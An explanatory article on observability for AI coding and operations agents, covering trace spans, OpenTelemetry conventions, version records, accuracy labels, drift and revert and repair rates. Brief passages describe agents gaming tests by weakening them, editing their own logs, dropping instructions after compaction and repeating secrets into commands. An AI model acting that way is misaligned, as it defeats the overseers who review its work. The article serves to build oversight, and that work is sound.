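# Observability for AI-assisted engineering: measuring the accuracy of coding and operations agents and detecting drift in their behaviour

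## What is there to observe when an agent does engineering work?

Observability for AI-assisted engineering is the practice of recording what AI agents do to software, and what happens to their work afterwards, in enough detail to tell whether the work is correct and whether the agents' behaviour is changing. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as file editors, command shells and deployment systems and taking in the results until it judges the task done. Coding agents write and change programs; operations agents change configuration, diagnose faults and respond to incidents in live systems. The word "observability" and much of the tooling come from the older work of keeping large web services running.

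Agents already do a good deal of this work. GitHub, the largest host of source code, counted 110 million pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a shared codebase) in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft. That was more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). The count doesn't show how much a person then rewrote or whether the change was any good. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and has since reached 75%, with human developers reviewing the code. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and each counted only activity on its own systems. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New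 Code* (2026) points out that the share across the industry remains unmeasured.

### One bug fix, from request to deployment

In an invented example, a company sells subscriptions, and customers in California complain that they lose access on the afternoon of their last paid day. This happens because the server ends every subscription at midnight Universal Time, which is four or five in the afternoon in California. An engineer asks a coding agent to find out why these subscriptions end early and fix the problem.

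*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles an engineer's request. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a search of the code for the word "expiry". If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

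For the subscription bug, the agent might read three files, run the existing tests, find the line that sets the expiry date, change it to add one day, write a new test, run all the tests, fix a formatting error, run the tests a last time and commit the change. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence for a bug in an authentication module. Real sessions are often about this size. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed sampled records of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026, covering 3.2 million users in the United States and 13.5 million sessions. The median session had 3 user messages, 15 model calls and 13 tool calls, and lasted 4.2 minutes. A tenth of sessions had more than 100 model calls. The agent itself initiated 87% of all model calls, so a person who reads only the conversation sees a small part of the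 work.

The *model* is the language model, which takes in text and returns text. The *harness* (some papers call it a scaffold) is the software around it: the system prompt, the tools, the default settings, and the rules for what to keep when the conversation grows too long. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. A change to either can change the results. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its *trajectory* is the ordered record of messages, actions and results, from the engineer's request to the closing message.

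A run's *output* is what it delivers, in this case the patch. Bolin notes that a software agent's primary output is often the code it writes or edits, and that the closing message only marks the end of the loop. That message ("I fixed the expiry bug") is easy to mistake for the output. The *process* is how the agent produced the output: what it read, what it tried, which tests it ran and when, and what it skipped or undid.

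A colleague now opens the pull request, sees a one-line change and passing tests, and approves it. The deployment system puts it live the same afternoon. The patch's *outcome* is what happens to it after that, whether it stays in place, someone reverts it, or it causes an incident. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the state of the environment when the run ends. In its example, an agent finishes with "Your flight has been booked", and the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. That check matters too, but it is a check on the output, and a reservation can exist when the run ends and still be for the wrong week.

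The subscription patch is wrong because it gives every customer an extra day, wherever they live, instead of calculating midnight in each customer's own time zone. The complaints from California stop, and the new test, which checks that a customer in California still has access at eight in the evening, passes. Customers don't report the error because it gives them free service.

### Why a healthy dashboard can sit on top of a wrong patch

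Existing software monitoring would not catch this. Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines monitoring as collecting, processing and displaying real-time quantitative data about a system. It recommends four signals above all others: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the machines are). After the subscription patch goes live, the access check responds as quickly as before, traffic and the error rate hold steady, and the servers have spare capacity.

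Google's chapter covers this kind of failure. A server can return the standard success code with the wrong content, and the chapter warns that only end-to-end tests can detect this. In the subscription case someone ran a test, but the agent had written it with the same misunderstanding that produced the patch.

Monitoring the agent as if it were a service does no better, because each model call came back on time and each command ran. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agent systems, gives two constructed examples of this problem. In the first, a user asks a medical scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds nothing free, yet every tool call returns a success code. In the second, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity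 and reimburses it, and every recorded step completes normally. The examples show that a task can fail even when every logged operation succeeds, but because they are constructed, they don't show how often this happens.

The Copilot data illustrate the same point at scale. Liu and colleagues had records of about 760 million model calls, with times, durations, token counts, model and tool names, and a flag for success or failure. They had no prompts, source code or tool arguments because of confidentiality. These records were enough to study how to run the computing infrastructure, which was the researchers' aim, but not to judge whether any one patch was right.

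Engineers usually explain observability by contrasting it with monitoring. Honeycomb, which sells observability tools, gave the classic short statement of the contrast in *Observability* (2017). On this account, monitoring means building a system and then checking it for known problems. Somebody decides in advance what could go wrong, sets a threshold, and waits for an alert. Observability means having recorded enough to ask any question about the system afterwards, including questions nobody foresaw. The term comes from control theory, where it measures how well one can infer a system's internal states from its external outputs. Honeycomb's typical example is users complaining while every dashboard is green. Its *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) restates the contrast for AI as whether people must choose their questions before a failure or can form them afterwards.

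The distinction is useful for the subscription bug, although Honeycomb, a vendor with an interest in drawing it sharply, granted in 2017 that the tools and practices overlap a great deal. Suppose an accountant notices a month later that renewals are arriving late. Nobody would have built an alert for the questions that follow. Which recent changes touched date arithmetic? Did an agent write them? Did it ever open the file that states when a contract ends? What instructions and which model version was it working with, and how many other patches rely on tests written by the same agent that wrote the patch? A company that kept the trajectory can answer in an hour, but one that kept only the patch and the response times has to guess, because running the agent again may not reproduce what it did the first time.

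However, a complete record does not include a judgment of whether the work was correct. Someone could read every step of the subscription run and still approve it if they shared the agent's idea of what "fixed" meant.

### Accuracy and drift

*Accuracy* is the share of a defined set of runs whose output meets a stated standard of correctness. If 90 of 100 bug-fix runs produce a patch that passes the tests, reviewers merge 75 of those patches, and 68 are still in place without repair after three months, the agent's accuracy is 90%, 75% or 68%, depending on the standard. Each figure rises if the company leaves out the runs where the agent gave up without delivering anything. The figures also depend on *labels*, which mark each output as right or wrong based on a test, a person's judgement or a later event. Labels can be wrong. The subscription patch would have counted as a success under all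 three standards if the accountant had been less attentive.

The standard itself may also be flawed. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's rules. The model found a loophole in the policy and failed the test as written, though Anthropic considered the result better for the customer than the one the test's designers intended.

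*Drift* is a change over time in how an agent behaves or performs on comparable tasks. The word covers two things that happen on very different timescales.

One kind of drift takes place inside a single run, when the agent gradually leaves its task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run fills it. Bolin explains that Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter list of items meant to represent what has happened so far. Other harnesses keep only the most recent part, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can discard early but important instructions. If the engineer's first message included "do not touch the billing rules", the agent might obey for an hour, then edit them once that instruction was no longer in its context. Liu and colleagues found compaction in 7.8% of Copilot sessions, where it removed over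 70% of the text the model had been working from. It isn't possible to tell from their records how often the removed text included anything important.

The other kind of drift occurs across a population of runs over weeks. Suppose a company's agents ran the full test suite before finishing 95 of 100 bug fixes in June, but only 70 of 100 in August. No single trajectory from August would reveal this change, since some runs in June also skipped the tests. The cause could be a new model version, an edited system prompt or a reorganised codebase. The two kinds of drift can be connected. For example, if an update makes the harness compact conversations sooner, agents lose their early instructions in more runs, and behaviour across the population shifts.

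Drift across runs is hard to see for two reasons. First, agents vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding in all three of three attempts. A single failure at a task that worked the day before is therefore weak evidence that the agent has changed. Second, the tasks may not be comparable. If engineers come to trust their agents and give them harder bugs, the success rate can fall even though the agents haven't changed.

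Others use "drift" differently. In *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company DesignVerse uses "AI coding drift" for agents that neglect a firm's existing code. DesignVerse says unmanaged agents used that code less than 60% of the time on legacy systems. That may be a real defect, but the figure measures performance at only one time. Calling it drift in the sense above would require an earlier measurement for comparison.

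### Process, output and outcome, and when each comes into view

An organisation therefore has three things it can watch. They become visible in a fixed order, and each can mislead in its own way.

| What to watch | In the subscription fix | When it becomes visible | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The agent never opens the file that defines when a contract ends | During the run, within seconds or minutes | A strange route can lead to a correct patch, and an orderly one to a wrong patch |
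| Output | A one-line patch with a new test | At the end of the run; review may take hours or days more | Tests and reviewers check only what they thought to check |
| Outcome | Renewals arrive late, and someone reverts the patch | Days to months after deployment | A fault that nobody notices looks the same as success |

Outcomes are the closest of the three to what the organisation cares about, but they arrive last. By the time the accountant raises the alarm, the same agent may have delivered hundreds of other patches. Only process can reveal a problem while the agent is still working, but the median Copilot session lasts about four minutes, so a person watching has little time to act. The practical advantage of output is that an organisation can hold a patch for as long as it likes before deploying it. This isn't possible when an operations agent restarts a live database, because the restart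 takes effect at once.

Some questions about an agent's process are simple enough to ask of every run. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests a few for coding agents, including whether the agent asks for clarification when a request is underspecified and whether it runs the local validator on a build file before declaring the change complete. A "no" gives a reviewer a reason to examine the patch more closely, but does not prove the patch wrong.

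An agent can also cause harm that does not show in the final result. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt 32 small tasks, such as processing a refund, three times each. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted a fault, for instance by making the agent select the wrong customer's order. Without any intervention, 25% of runs ended with the correct result. This rose to 99% when an evaluator told the agent at the end that it had failed and let it try to repair the damage. The share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because every change to an order left an audit record that no later correction could erase. A company that inspected only the final state of the orders would therefore have missed unsafe operations in about half of the repaired runs. Since the researchers chose the faults, these percentages don't measure how often agents go wrong unprompted.

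## What has to be recorded, and where?

When renewals start arriving late, the evidence about the subscription patch is spread across several records, each missing something that another contains. The harness stores the agent's exchanges with the model, the version-control system stores the patch, the deployment system records when it went live, and a support ticket contains the accountant's complaint.

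| Layer | What it reveals about the subscription fix | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Which model answered, how long it took and how much text went in and out; with content switched on, everything the model had to work from | Whether the actions that the model requested took place |
| Tool calls | Which files the agent read, which commands it ran and what came back | Anything a command did beyond its printed result |
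| Files and processes on the machine | Every file that changed and every program that started, including programs that a script started | The reason, and whether the agent or an engineer working under the same account was responsible |
| Version control | The exact lines that changed | Everything the agent read, tried and undid before the commit |
| Continuous integration (automatic building and testing of each proposed change) | The tests pass on a clean machine | Errors that no test covers, such as the extra day |
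| Deployment | Which version went live, where and when | Whether the new behaviour is right |
| Incidents | Renewals are late, since when, and what the responders blamed | Faults that nobody reports |

The difference between a tool call and its effects on the machine matters most when an agent runs a script. "Run the release script" is one tool call, even if the script rewrites forty files and contacts three servers. Operating-system auditing can record those effects, but it can't link them to a step in the agent's run unless every program the harness starts receives an identifier from it.

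A request can also fail. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 Copilot sessions from one developer's workstation and found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never succeeded. A log that records each edit when it is requested would list those 40 as done.

Operations agents often don't produce the records in the middle of the table. An agent that changes a firewall rule through a cloud provider's control interface produces no commit, test run or deployment. The only evidence is its tool calls and the provider's change log. The company also has to save the old rule before the change, because no version history holds it.

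### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Engineers already use distributed tracing to follow one piece of work through many systems. A *span* is a record of one operation, with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of named values called attributes. Most spans also carry the identifier of a parent span, which records the larger operation they belong to. A *trace* is the linked set of spans for one piece of work. OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with free software, for producing these records in a form that different vendors' tools can read. Its "semantic conventions" standardise the names used in the records, so that a model call looks the same whichever product recorded it.

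OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each operation a name from a short list. A model call is usually named `chat`, and running a tool is named `execute_tool`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds `create_agent` and `invoke_agent`. An `invoke_agent` span covers a whole piece of work by an agent and can include the agent's name and version.

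The conventions require every record of a model call to include the operation name and the provider, as well as the name of the requested model, the conversation's identifier and the type of error where these exist. They recommend recording token counts (a token is a fragment of text, often about four characters), the reason the model stopped, and the name of the model that answered. The system prompt, the input and output messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls are all optional, although these are the fields that would reveal what the agent was doing.

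This is deliberate, because OpenTelemetry treats such content as sensitive and often large. Its rule is that instrumentation "SHOULD NOT capture them by default" but should let users switch capture on. A company can leave content out, put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry suggests putting content on the spans in test environments, and storing it separately in production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern. A common way to write those references is planned but not yet in the specification, so each company has to design its own.

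The conventions are also unfinished. Nearly every attribute specific to generative AI has the status "Development", so its name or meaning may change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project moved all the generative AI attributes to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release there as of 21 August. The details above come from the edition before the move.

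Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens and split `invoke_agent` into two kinds of span. After an attribute is renamed, a dashboard that filters on the old name shows a sudden drop in activity even though the agents are working as before. Existing instrumentation keeps the old names unless someone opts in to the new ones, so two teams in one company can use different names for the same thing. Honeycomb documents a way to translate attributes before they reach its storage.

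### The subscription fix as a tree of spans

With content recording switched on, the trace of the subscription fix might look like this. Times are in minutes and seconds from the start of the run.

```
start  span                            content (opt-in)
0:00   invoke_agent code-fixer         "find out why these subscriptions end early"
0:00   ├─ chat model-a
0:04   ├─ execute_tool search_code     "expiry"
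0:05   ├─ chat model-a
0:09   ├─ execute_tool read_file       billing/expiry.py
0:10   ├─ chat model-a
0:15   ├─ execute_tool read_file       billing/access.py
0:16   ├─ chat model-a
0:20   ├─ execute_tool read_file       tests/test_expiry.py
0:21   ├─ chat model-a
0:30   ├─ execute_tool run_command     existing tests: pass
1:05   ├─ chat model-a
1:20   ├─ execute_tool edit_file       billing/expiry.py: add one day
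1:21   ├─ chat model-a
1:38   ├─ execute_tool edit_file       tests/test_expiry.py: new test
1:39   ├─ chat model-a
1:43   ├─ execute_tool run_command     all tests: pass; formatting: fail
2:20   ├─ chat model-a
2:26   ├─ execute_tool edit_file       billing/expiry.py: fix formatting
2:27   ├─ chat model-a
2:30   ├─ execute_tool run_command     all tests: pass; formatting: pass
3:07   ├─ chat model-a
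3:12   ├─ execute_tool run_command     commit
3:13   └─ chat model-a                 "I fixed the expiry bug"
```

Under the default settings, the right-hand column is empty. An engineer could tell that the agent read three files but not which ones, so they could not discover that it never opened the file that defines when a contract ends. The four commands would look alike, although three ran tests and one made the commit.

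Error flags help little. The wrong patch raises no error anywhere in the tree. The formatting failure might raise one, and Honeycomb advises passing a failed tool call's error status up to the parent span, which here would flag the entire run for a mistake the agent fixed within a minute.

When work passes between several agents, the messages need spans too. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records each phase of the work, agent turn, message sent or received, tool call and model call. For messages, it can store a short preview and a *hash*, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes. This lets engineers compare two runs message by message without keeping the full text.

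The tool can also inject faults at the points where it records. It can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool call time out, or return a garbled answer in place of the model's. The affected span keeps its type and gains attributes that name the fault. Engineers can use these faults to test their instrumentation. If they drop a message on purpose and can't find the gap in the trace, they would probably miss an accidental loss too.

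Seyedghorban and colleagues tested llmmas-otel on a demonstration with two agents, a planner and a coder, and on ChatDev, an existing system in which several agents design, write and test a program. Each system attempted 30 programming tasks five times under each of three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay to the first model call in planning, and a one-second delay to a message between agents. In the demonstration, the delayed model call lengthened the run by 1.05 seconds on average and the delayed message by 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, the average increases were 48 and 59 seconds, but the median increases were only 14 and 7 seconds.

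They attribute the ChatDev figures to one small delay cascading through many later steps. Ordinary variation may explain part of the effect, since agents take different routes on different attempts, and a few very long runs would pull the average far above the median. The experiment used only delays, so it doesn't test whether such traces help find the cause of a wrong program.

### The version record

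A trace describes one run. To track drift across runs, a company also needs to record what each run consisted of. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why an agent behaved differently in August than in June.

| Field | Invented example | Change it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested, and model that answered | `model-a`; `model-a-2026-08-02` | The vendor has pointed a general name at a newer model |
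| Harness version | 4.2.1 | Different default settings, or earlier compaction of long conversations |
| Hash of the system prompt | `9c41…` | Someone has edited the standing instructions |
| Reasoning setting | medium | The model spends more or less computation before it answers |
| Tool versions | test runner 8.3 | A tool returns different or shorter results |
| Repository commit at the start | `e07b…` | Engineers have reorganised the code, or changed instruction files stored with it |

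In the earlier example, agents ran the full test suite less often in August than in June. An engineer can look for the cause by grouping the August runs by each field in turn. If the fall occurs only in runs with harness version 4.2.1, that version is the first thing to investigate. If two fields changed on the same day, the engineer can't tell from the record which one caused the fall, which is a reason to change one thing at a time. If no field changed, the tasks may have become different, or the vendor may have changed the model without changing its name.

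OpenTelemetry's conventions cover part of this record. They have separate fields for the requested model and the one that answered (the specification's examples are `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`). They also have fields for an agent's version and for sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The model-call span in the edition before the June move has no field for the reasoning setting, the prompt's hash or the repository commit, so a company has to add its own.

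A system prompt often contains the date or the name of the working folder, so hashing all of it would produce a new value for every run. The fixed part needs its own hash, and the company has to keep a copy of each version, because a hash shows that the text changed but not how. A commit identifier does not capture edits that were uncommitted when the run began. The company should record the model for each call, not just for the run, because Liu and colleagues observed users switching models during Copilot sessions.

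### From run to commit to deployment to incident

To learn which runs caused trouble later, a company has to connect records that different systems made at different times. The chain has four links:

1. When the agent commits its change, the harness writes the run's identifier into the commit message.
2. The build system stamps the finished program with the commit's identifier.
3. The deployment system records which build went live, where and when.
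4. Whoever resolves the incident enters the deployment, and if possible the commit, that caused it.

An engineer can follow this chain backwards, from late renewals to the run that added a day, or forwards, from all runs under harness 4.2.1 to the incidents that followed.

The first link breaks easily. Many teams "squash" a branch when they merge it, which replaces its commits with a single new commit under a new identifier. The agent's original commit message is lost unless the person merging keeps it. Storing the pull request number with both the run and the merged commit restores the link.

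Human edits can also obscure who wrote a line. If an engineer adjusts the agent's line before merging, the version history lists the engineer as its last author. The agent can also be blamed for a faulty line that an engineer added to its pull request. A hash of the patch as the agent delivered it will at least show whether anyone changed it before the merge. Sometimes the agent's authorship is never recorded, because the agent committed under the engineer's account or the engineer pasted its code into a file by hand.

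A deployment may carry thirty commits, and a hurried incident report may name only the deployment, so the link between an incident and a particular commit can be lost. A company that discards every run with a broken link will probably distort its figures, because patches that engineers reworked heavily are among the most likely to lose their link, and they may well be the agent's weaker ones.

Guessing the connection from timing is a poor substitute for recording it. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which the later session read a file that the earlier one had written, with a median gap of 8.8 days between writing and reading. A rule that linked sessions when one started within ten minutes of the other's end flagged seven pairs and got six right, but missed the other 18. Some of the 24 pairs may be false, because the researchers matched files by path, not content, and something outside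 the sessions could have overwritten a file before it was read. Their method covers only files passed between sessions, not deployments or incidents.

### Reconstructing runs from a vendor's logs

A company that has not instrumented its agents can still use the session logs that coding tools leave on engineers' machines. Khan and K S's prototype, Soei, does this for Copilot in VS Code. It pairs each request with its completion, discards the text of messages and commands, and writes the remaining events to a ledger. They ran it on all 45 agent sessions available on the first author's workstation at Intel, from 23 April to 5 October 2026. These held 102,233 raw records, including 20,577 tool executions.

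From the ledger, they estimated that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The estimate depended heavily on how they recognised a check. On the same logs, their first set of rules gave 42.1% and their fourth 25.1%, before a correction for measured errors. The early rules counted conventional tests but missed cases where the agent ran the edited script or opened the page in a browser. Even the final rules detect only that a check ran, not whether it passed. The data come from one developer working on one product, so the percentage is weak evidence about other teams.

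Monitoring tools can miss or misread data in logs of this kind. Nineteen of the 45 sessions lasted more than a day, and six transcripts larger than two megabytes contained 48.1% of all the data. A tool that reads only the last day, or only two megabytes per session, would miss much of the longest work. Vendors also change their log formats without notice. If an update renames the tool that runs commands, a script that counts test runs by tool name will wrongly report that agents have stopped testing. Soei's design labels unfamiliar formats as unknown instead of guessing, and calls for testing the log parser against real sample records from each format version. Live instrumentation needs similar upkeep because it has to be maintained as the underlying framework changes (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

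Many vendors return only a summary of the reasoning text that a model generates before it acts, or none of it. A company can then record how many reasoning tokens it paid for but not what they contained, and a summary may omit the assumption that led to the extra day. Liu and colleagues' token counts also exclude reasoning. The actions are a more reliable basis for reconstructing what happened, because the harness had to carry them out.

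### Volume, sampling and retention

The week of Copilot data that Liu and colleagues analysed contained 761 million model calls and 775 million tool calls. Recording one span per call would produce 1.5 billion spans, or about 480 per user. At the same rate, a company with 500 engineers would produce 240,000 spans a week, which would fill about a quarter of a gigabyte at a kilobyte each. Few companies of that size need to discard any spans.

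Content takes far more space, because the harness sends the conversation again with every model call. At four bytes a token, the study's 44.9 trillion prompt tokens work out to about 28 gigabytes a week for the same 500 engineers. Most of this is repetition, since on average 90% of the prompt tokens in a session came from a cache of text the model had already processed. Storing each message once, instead of every full prompt, might therefore reduce the total to a few gigabytes a week.

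Organisations with more traffic keep only a sample. The simplest method is to decide at the start of a run whether to record it. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should supply a few attributes for this decision, such as the operation, the provider and the requested model. These don't show that the run is about to edit billing code. If the company keeps one run in a hundred, there is a 99% chance that it has no trace of the subscription fix when the accountant calls. Whatever the method, sampling has to keep or drop whole runs, because a trace with random spans missing can't show whether the agent skipped a step.

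The alternative is to hold all of a run's spans briefly and decide at the end whether to keep them. A company can then keep every run that touched billing code, met an error or led to a merged patch. But these rules make the sample unrepresentative. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and the company keeps all the failures but only a tenth of the 950 successes. The stored data then contain 50 failures and 95 successes, so the failure rate appears to be 34% when it is actually 5%. The company can correct the figure by counting each stored success ten times, but only if it recorded the sampling rate with each run.

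How long to keep records depends on how late outcomes arrive. If traces expire after 30 days and the accountant notices the problem after five weeks, the evidence is gone. The version record and the identifiers that link a run to its commit are small enough to keep for years. Full content can expire sooner, except for runs that someone has connected to an incident.

### Secrets, tampering and the engineers' privacy

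Keeping records for longer increases the damage if they leak. Khan and K S searched their raw logs for text resembling passwords and access keys and found it in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these were prompts typed by the developer. Another 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were tool arguments, because the agent repeated secrets in its replies and put them into commands. Most matches may be harmless, but 208 had the exact form of a known type of access token, and these contained five distinct tokens.

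Soei filters records before it stores them. The same search found nothing in its ledger, as expected, because the ledger keeps no message text. Removing secrets is harder for a company that wants to keep content for investigations, because pattern matching finds only secrets in a familiar format.

A coding agent that runs with an engineer's permissions can usually edit or delete its own log file if the file is on the same disk, whether by accident during a clean-up or otherwise. Soei makes such changes detectable with a chain of hashes. The hash of record *i* is *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*), where *H* is the hash function, *eᵢ* is the content of the record and ‖ joins the previous hash to that content. Changing any record changes its hash and every later one. In a test, the check detected a change to one entry in the middle of the ledger. The ledger took up 15.2 megabytes, a fifth of the size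 of the raw logs, and checking the entire chain took a third of a second.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate the hash chain from the altered record onwards, and the chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. It is safer to send each record, or at least the latest hash, straight to a machine the agent can't write to. Other systems' logs can also help identify missing records, because a commit that matches no recorded run, or a cloud change that matches no tool call, points to a gap.

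All these records also describe people. Khan and K S could count 195 occasions on which the developer returned after more than half an hour away, with a median absence of two and a half hours, without needing any message text. Liu and colleagues replaced names with anonymous identifiers but could still use those identifiers to link one person's concurrent sessions. A manager with similar data could watch staff instead of agents, and engineers who expect this have a reason to work outside the recorded tools. A company can limit the risk by reporting results per agent version rather than per person, restricting access to prompts and deleting them early. If it removes engineers' identities entirely, however, it may mistake a change in who uses the agent for a change in the agent.

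## How is the accuracy of a coding agent measured in real work?

With linked records, a company can look up what happened to any patch, but it still has to decide which patches were right. It can use several labels for this, and the ones it can get quickly are only loosely related to what it cares about.

| Label | When it arrives | How it misleads | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | Seconds to minutes | Most wrong code compiles too | Delete the part that fails |
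| It passes the tests | Minutes to hours | Tests cover only what somebody foresaw, and strict tests reject some correct code | Weaken a test, or write code that handles only the tested cases |
| It passes review | Hours to days | Reviewers disagree, and busy ones approve without reading closely | Pick a lenient reviewer |
| Someone merges it | Hours to weeks | Teams turn down good patches too, for instance when someone else has already fixed the bug | Split one change into several easy ones |
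| It survives without revert or repair | Weeks to months | A fault that nobody notices counts as success | Hide the repair inside a later feature |
| It causes no incident | Months or longer | Incidents are rare and hard to trace to one change | Blame the incident on something else |

The subscription patch earns the first four labels in an afternoon. It keeps the fifth until the accountant notices the late renewals.

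### Review and merging

Teams can easily compile and test an agent's code on every run, but the test results depend on who wrote the tests. Review adds a second opinion, but not every change is reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted formal reviews by a human other than the author at 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received such a review. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

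*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

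Human review did not keep up with total volume, which grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. They warn that it is weak evidence of quality, because review before merging had become more lenient and more automated.

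Merging is a poor label for correctness in other ways too. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett cite a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. A company that counts every rejection as an error would therefore understate its agents' accuracy. Merged patches can also have problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. Most of the problems it found were patterns that make code hard to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe.

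### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

A revert suggests that a change was faulty, because somebody chose to undo it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out some decline.

A wrong change produces a revert only if someone notices the fault and then undoes the change instead of repairing it. The revert rate is therefore a product of three numbers:

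```
revert rate = share of changes that are wrong
            × share of wrong changes that someone notices
            × share of noticed faults that the team reverts
```

Suppose 10% of changes are wrong, engineers notice 60% of the wrong changes, and they revert half of the ones they notice. The revert rate is 3%. If the share of wrong changes rises to 15% while overloaded engineers notice only 40% of them, the revert rate is still 3%.

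Rapid growth also lowers the measured revert rate. If a company merges 1,000 changes in May and 2,000 in June, and reverts 5% of each month's changes a month later, June has 50 reverts against 2,000 merges, or 2.5%. The company can avoid this distortion by tracking each month's changes for a fixed period after they are merged. Even if the revert rate stays constant, the number of reverted changes triples when volume triples.

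Teams often repair a fault without reverting anything. He and colleagues estimate that, by April 2026, AI use had multiplied each developer's bug-fix pull requests by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The researchers had no issue-tracker data to tell whether the extra fixes cleared an old backlog or repaired new mistakes. They did find that developers opened more fixes in the week after merging an AI-labelled change, but developers also opened more feature changes, by nearly the same margin. This check covers only fixes by the same developer, so it misses faults that a colleague repaired.

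*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked directly for repairs to 4,505 merged agent pull requests in popular open-source projects, following each for 30 days. A later fix touched the same file in 22.9% of cases, but only 4.5% had a fix that repaired the earlier change itself. A language model made most of these judgements. A person rechecked 60 of the fixes it had identified and confirmed 54.

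Over the same period, the repair rate was 3.7% for agent changes and 2.3% for human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the repairs within 30 days came in the first week, so the repair label gives a usable early measure, but it misses repairs in other files and those made after more than a month.

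Reverts and repairs can rank agents in opposite orders. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured reverts over 90 days in the same public collection of agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used. OpenAI's Codex had the lowest revert rate of five agents (6.1%, compared with 11.5% for humans) but the highest rate of verified repairs (5.5%). Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks with little supervision, had the highest revert rate (14.5%) but a repair rate of 3.7%.

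The way Kraishan identified reverts may be part of the explanation. He searched the history of each pull request's most-changed file for commit messages that looked like reverts. This could count the reversal of someone else's change to that file, and it misses rewrites whose messages don't mention a revert.

### How long agent-written code survives

Researchers can also track how long each line stays unchanged. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. When each pull request counted equally, an agent's line was 17% less likely to be modified at any given moment than a human's line in the same repository (hazard ratio 0.83).

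Other teams reached different conclusions, so *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reanalysed the data under 88 combinations of measurement choices. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code under nearly all of them. The result for Devin depended on the method. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent. Only three, no more than would be expected by chance, found this after allowing for the way one commit often changes many lines in the same repository.

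Including third-party code copied into a repository also raised the share of human lines that were later modified, from 30.1% to 50.3% when every line was counted equally.

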